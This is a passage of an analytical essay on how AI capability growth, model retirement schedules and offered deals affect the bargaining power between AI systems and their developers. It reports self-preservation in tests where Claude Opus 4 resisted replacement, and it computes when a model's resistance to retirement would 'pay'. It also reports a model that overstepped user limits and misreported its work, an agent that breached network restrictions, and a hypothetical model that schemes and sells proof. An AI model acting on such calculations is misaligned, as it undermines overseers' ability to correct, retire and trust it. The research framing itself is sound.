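This growth shifts bargaining power only to the extent that the ability to complete longer tasks changes AI systems' chance of winning a conflict. As an illustration, suppose their odds of winning double whenever their time horizon doubles. The table shows how much their chance of winning rises over each interval, both from a starting point of 1% and around an even chance, where the rise is largest.

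| Interval | Growth in time horizon | Increase from a 1% chance | Increase around an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.6% | 0.00006 | 0.002 |
| One month | 21% | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Two months (one generation) | 47% | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| One year | 10-fold | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Two years | 100-fold | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Capability grows at the same rate throughout, but a side that starts at 1% gains 8 percentage points in the first year and 41 in the second. A year in which the balance of power hardly changes is therefore weak evidence that the next year will be similar. The cumulative condition is less likely to give a wrong answer because of this slow early period. With the running example's costs and discount rate, it holds at the start if the declining side can foresee growth a little more than 13 months ahead.

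When the AI systems have about an even chance of winning, one generation raises that chance by slightly less than the threshold of about 0.10, so the one-period condition narrowly fails. If the odds of winning instead quadrupled whenever the time horizon doubled, the largest increase would be about 0.19, and the condition would hold. Nobody has measured how the odds change with the time horizon, so time horizons are not enough to determine whether a generation is a dangerous step.

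Even the growth in capability is hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Single estimates are also very uncertain, a problem Lee (2026) discusses in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For Claude Opus 4.6, time horizon estimates range from 5 to 66 hours. At METR's growth rate, that range covers more than a year of progress, so it could easily hide the difference between two successive models.

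Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If real work is the better guide to power, then power shifts less during the intervals in the table than benchmarks suggest.

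The two readings also need different measures. The class reading needs a measure of how fast AI systems gain on people, who may use other AI systems to defend themselves, while the single-model reading needs one of how fast successors and oversight improve. A shorter doubling time would help the developer only if it can trust the new models to monitor the old one.

### Smooth or stepwise growth

METR's investigation at Anthropic found that benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden step, at Anthropic's Mythos class of models, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. With the internal models included, progress looks like a steady acceleration, so a jump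 seen by outsiders can be a series of smaller gains for the developer.

Further evidence comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

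*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Models still improved greatly in that time, mostly through post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering. Pretraining then started to improve quickly again. Total capability may therefore grow more smoothly than any one of its sources, because one source can speed up while another stalls.

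Faster smooth growth leaves the parties the option of meeting more often, which a jump does not. But if power follows pretraining loss, which it may not, a declining side that extrapolated from the years before 2026 would have badly underestimated how much power it was about to lose.

The loss record contains only one point per model, so it can't show what happens between models. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact.

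Other measures give mixed evidence on how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. The fourth, a test called WeirdML, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models.

### Power that moves between releases

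A developer can also change what a model is able to do without releasing a new one, by giving it more speed, copies, tools or permissions. OpenAI's *Changelog* contains several examples from 2026:

- On February 3, GPT-5.2 started to run about 40% faster, with no change to the model itself.
- On February 10, OpenAI added a tool that lets models run commands on a hosted computer, along with network access for the isolated environments in which they work.
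- On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so the same budget bought five times as much work.

On September 29, OpenAI also gave agents built on its service a browser to work in, while the customer's software handles sign-ins and approves access to websites. On March 23, between the launches of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Anthropic began letting Claude operate some users' computers. Both changes were for customers, and the permissions that developers give models inside their own companies may matter more for a conflict.

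Continued training can also change a model while its name stays the same. OpenAI regularly replaces the "chat-latest" model it offers developers with a newer version. It did so on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026, at intervals of about four and six weeks, which was more often than it released new leading models.

Permissions can limit what a model does with its abilities. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Removing the safeguards would shift power without new training.

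The shift may start with internal use. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, so the exact figures deserve little weight. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's progress, but Rodriguez notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this estimate from the public report. If the estimate is roughly right, unreleased models are already affecting how soon the next shift in power comes.

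Shifts in power can also reverse within a day. On June 12, 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5. It restored access on July 1. The terms changed twice within three weeks for both customers and the models. This supports treating a day as the shortest period for which a developer's terms are likely to stay fixed, even when its releases are months apart.

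### Developers that changed the step

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside services when this could be unsafe, or gave a less reliable account of what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

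OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October would have split the 75 days between the two public Astra releases into steps of about six and five weeks. OpenAI shelved it instead, which kept a less trustworthy model away from users but probably made the next public step larger. Cancelling a release reduces the total shift only if the developer also slows its internal work, and OpenAI said it would keep refining the underlying model.

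In a separate case, OpenAI did temporarily stop internal work after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. The company ended the affected training run and paused training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable systems that involved tools. Such a pause delays the growth of power itself, but the company that ordered it also decides when to end it.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would apply to several developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and contains the same information as pretraining loss.

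Goldstein's proposed cap limits growth per year, while these limits would apply to a level of capability, however long it took to reach. In the running example, a lasting ceiling of 0.30 on the rising side's chance of winning would keep the cumulative condition from ever holding. But a ceiling that both sides expect to rise to 0.6 within two years would make no difference. Evolving limits can therefore prevent the commitment problem only if better safeguards keep the chance of winning low as capability rises, or if the labs are willing to stop.

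The weakest part of the proposal is its measure, perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which improves models after pretraining. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. thezvi adds that companies split text into units differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

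OpenAI's record supports Kaplan's main objection. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of the capability gains up to GPT-5.2. A better measure would also count training after pretraining, tools and the number of copies, but it would be more complicated and probably harder for outsiders to verify.

### Estimating the replacement hazard

Published retirement dates allow a rough estimate of the replacement hazard, λ. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns and endoflife.date. The dates apply to the companies' services for software developers. Each Claude model's starting date is the one in its technical name, which is usually within a few weeks of its release.

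| Model | Start | Retirement | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
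| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 (planned) | 17 |

Eleven Claude models from the third generation onward have reached their retirement dates, after an average of about 16 months in service. That average leaves out models still in service. Including the 14 that are generally available, there have been 11 retirements in about 21.5 model-years of service, a retirement rate (λ) of about 50% a year.

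But the hazard rises sharply after the first year. None of the 11 models left service before it was about a year old, and all 11 retirements took place in the roughly 3.6 model-years of service past that age, a rate of about 300% a year. A Claude model that completes its first year therefore has about four more months of service on average. In the earlier calculation, where a model gains nothing after retirement, the chance of success needed to justify resistance falls from about 6% at launch to below 2% after the first year.

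An AI model with a known retirement date corresponds to a player who knows which round is last. Under its published policy, Anthropic gives tentative retirement dates of "not sooner than" one year after launch for models still in service, and promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialized versions, but may give only about two weeks for previews.

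The estimate also depends on what counts as service. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was four months after its release, but software developers can use it for another year. A model is its developer's strongest for an even shorter time, about two months, which corresponds to a hazard of roughly 600% a year. This last figure may be the relevant one for a model whose goal is to influence its developer's research. Unreleased models have no published retirement dates.

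### What a retired model can expect

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The same commitment applies to models that Anthropic uses significantly internally from then on. The company also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences about future models, but it does not promise to act on them.

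One of its reasons is safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly favored ethical means but turned to misaligned behavior when the scenario left no other option. This fits the single-model reading, but tests that leave only bad options are weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur in practice.

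If its weights are preserved, a model can expect to be stored rather than deleted. That might matter to a model that values its own survival, but storage alone does not advance any other goals it may have. A chance of returning to service would be worth more. At a hazard of 100% a year, a one-in-ten chance of receiving half the flow of benefits after retirement would raise the chance of success a model needs to justify resistance from about 5% to about 10%. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models available again but has not given a date.

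The promise to store weights is fairly credible because it costs little to keep. Keeping a model in service is much more expensive, since costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models a company serves. Storing the weights still leaves open the later compensation that Redwood Research proposes.

Anthropic did more than store Claude Opus 3 after retiring it on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept the model available to paying users of its app, and to software developers on request. In its retirement interviews, the model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, where it would publish a weekly essay for at least three months. Staff would review each essay before publication but rarely veto one.

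This is a precedent for one unusually popular model, and Anthropic says it is not committing to do the same for others. The arrangement's only fixed term is short. A current model could reasonably conclude that its developer will store it and ask what it wants, but not that it will keep receiving benefits for years.

User demand can also delay a model's retirement. OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time, then retired it there in February 2026. It also says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Both depend on what customers want, so they give a model a reason to be useful to customers but don't entitle it to keep running.

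### Deals offered to models

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic made a real offer to Claude 3 Opus. They gave the model a way to object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some versions also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. They wanted to see whether this would keep the model from lying to them. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000.

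The donation made no more difference than an offer to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This may be because a credible way to be heard is enough for some models, or because the donation was too small or too hard to believe. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations.

The test required only an objection from the model and a donation from the researchers. Both could be done quickly, so the test avoided the main difficulty of a long-term deal. It shows that a model can respond to an offer, but not that it would trust a promise due after its retirement or keep its own side of a deal for years.

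Anthropic has also met some requests from models without asking for anything in return. Before its retirement, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked Anthropic to standardize its interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published guidance for users. Such cases may build trust, but they aren't deals, because the model gave up nothing and had no way to withhold anything.

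Transformer points out that it is unclear whether the other party to a deal is a single conversation or the model as a whole. The Greenblatt and Fish offer could work with either, since each objection was complete in itself. Even a two-month deal would need to settle the question, because it would have to bind conversations that hadn't started when the parties agreed to it.

Repeating a short deal can also create a bad incentive. If a developer pays for every piece of evidence that a model has schemed, the model might scheme, keep the proof and sell it later. A single payment for past conduct, with no promise of another, largely avoids this. Frequent payments are safer for tasks the developer wants repeated than for confessions, which it hopes will become unnecessary.
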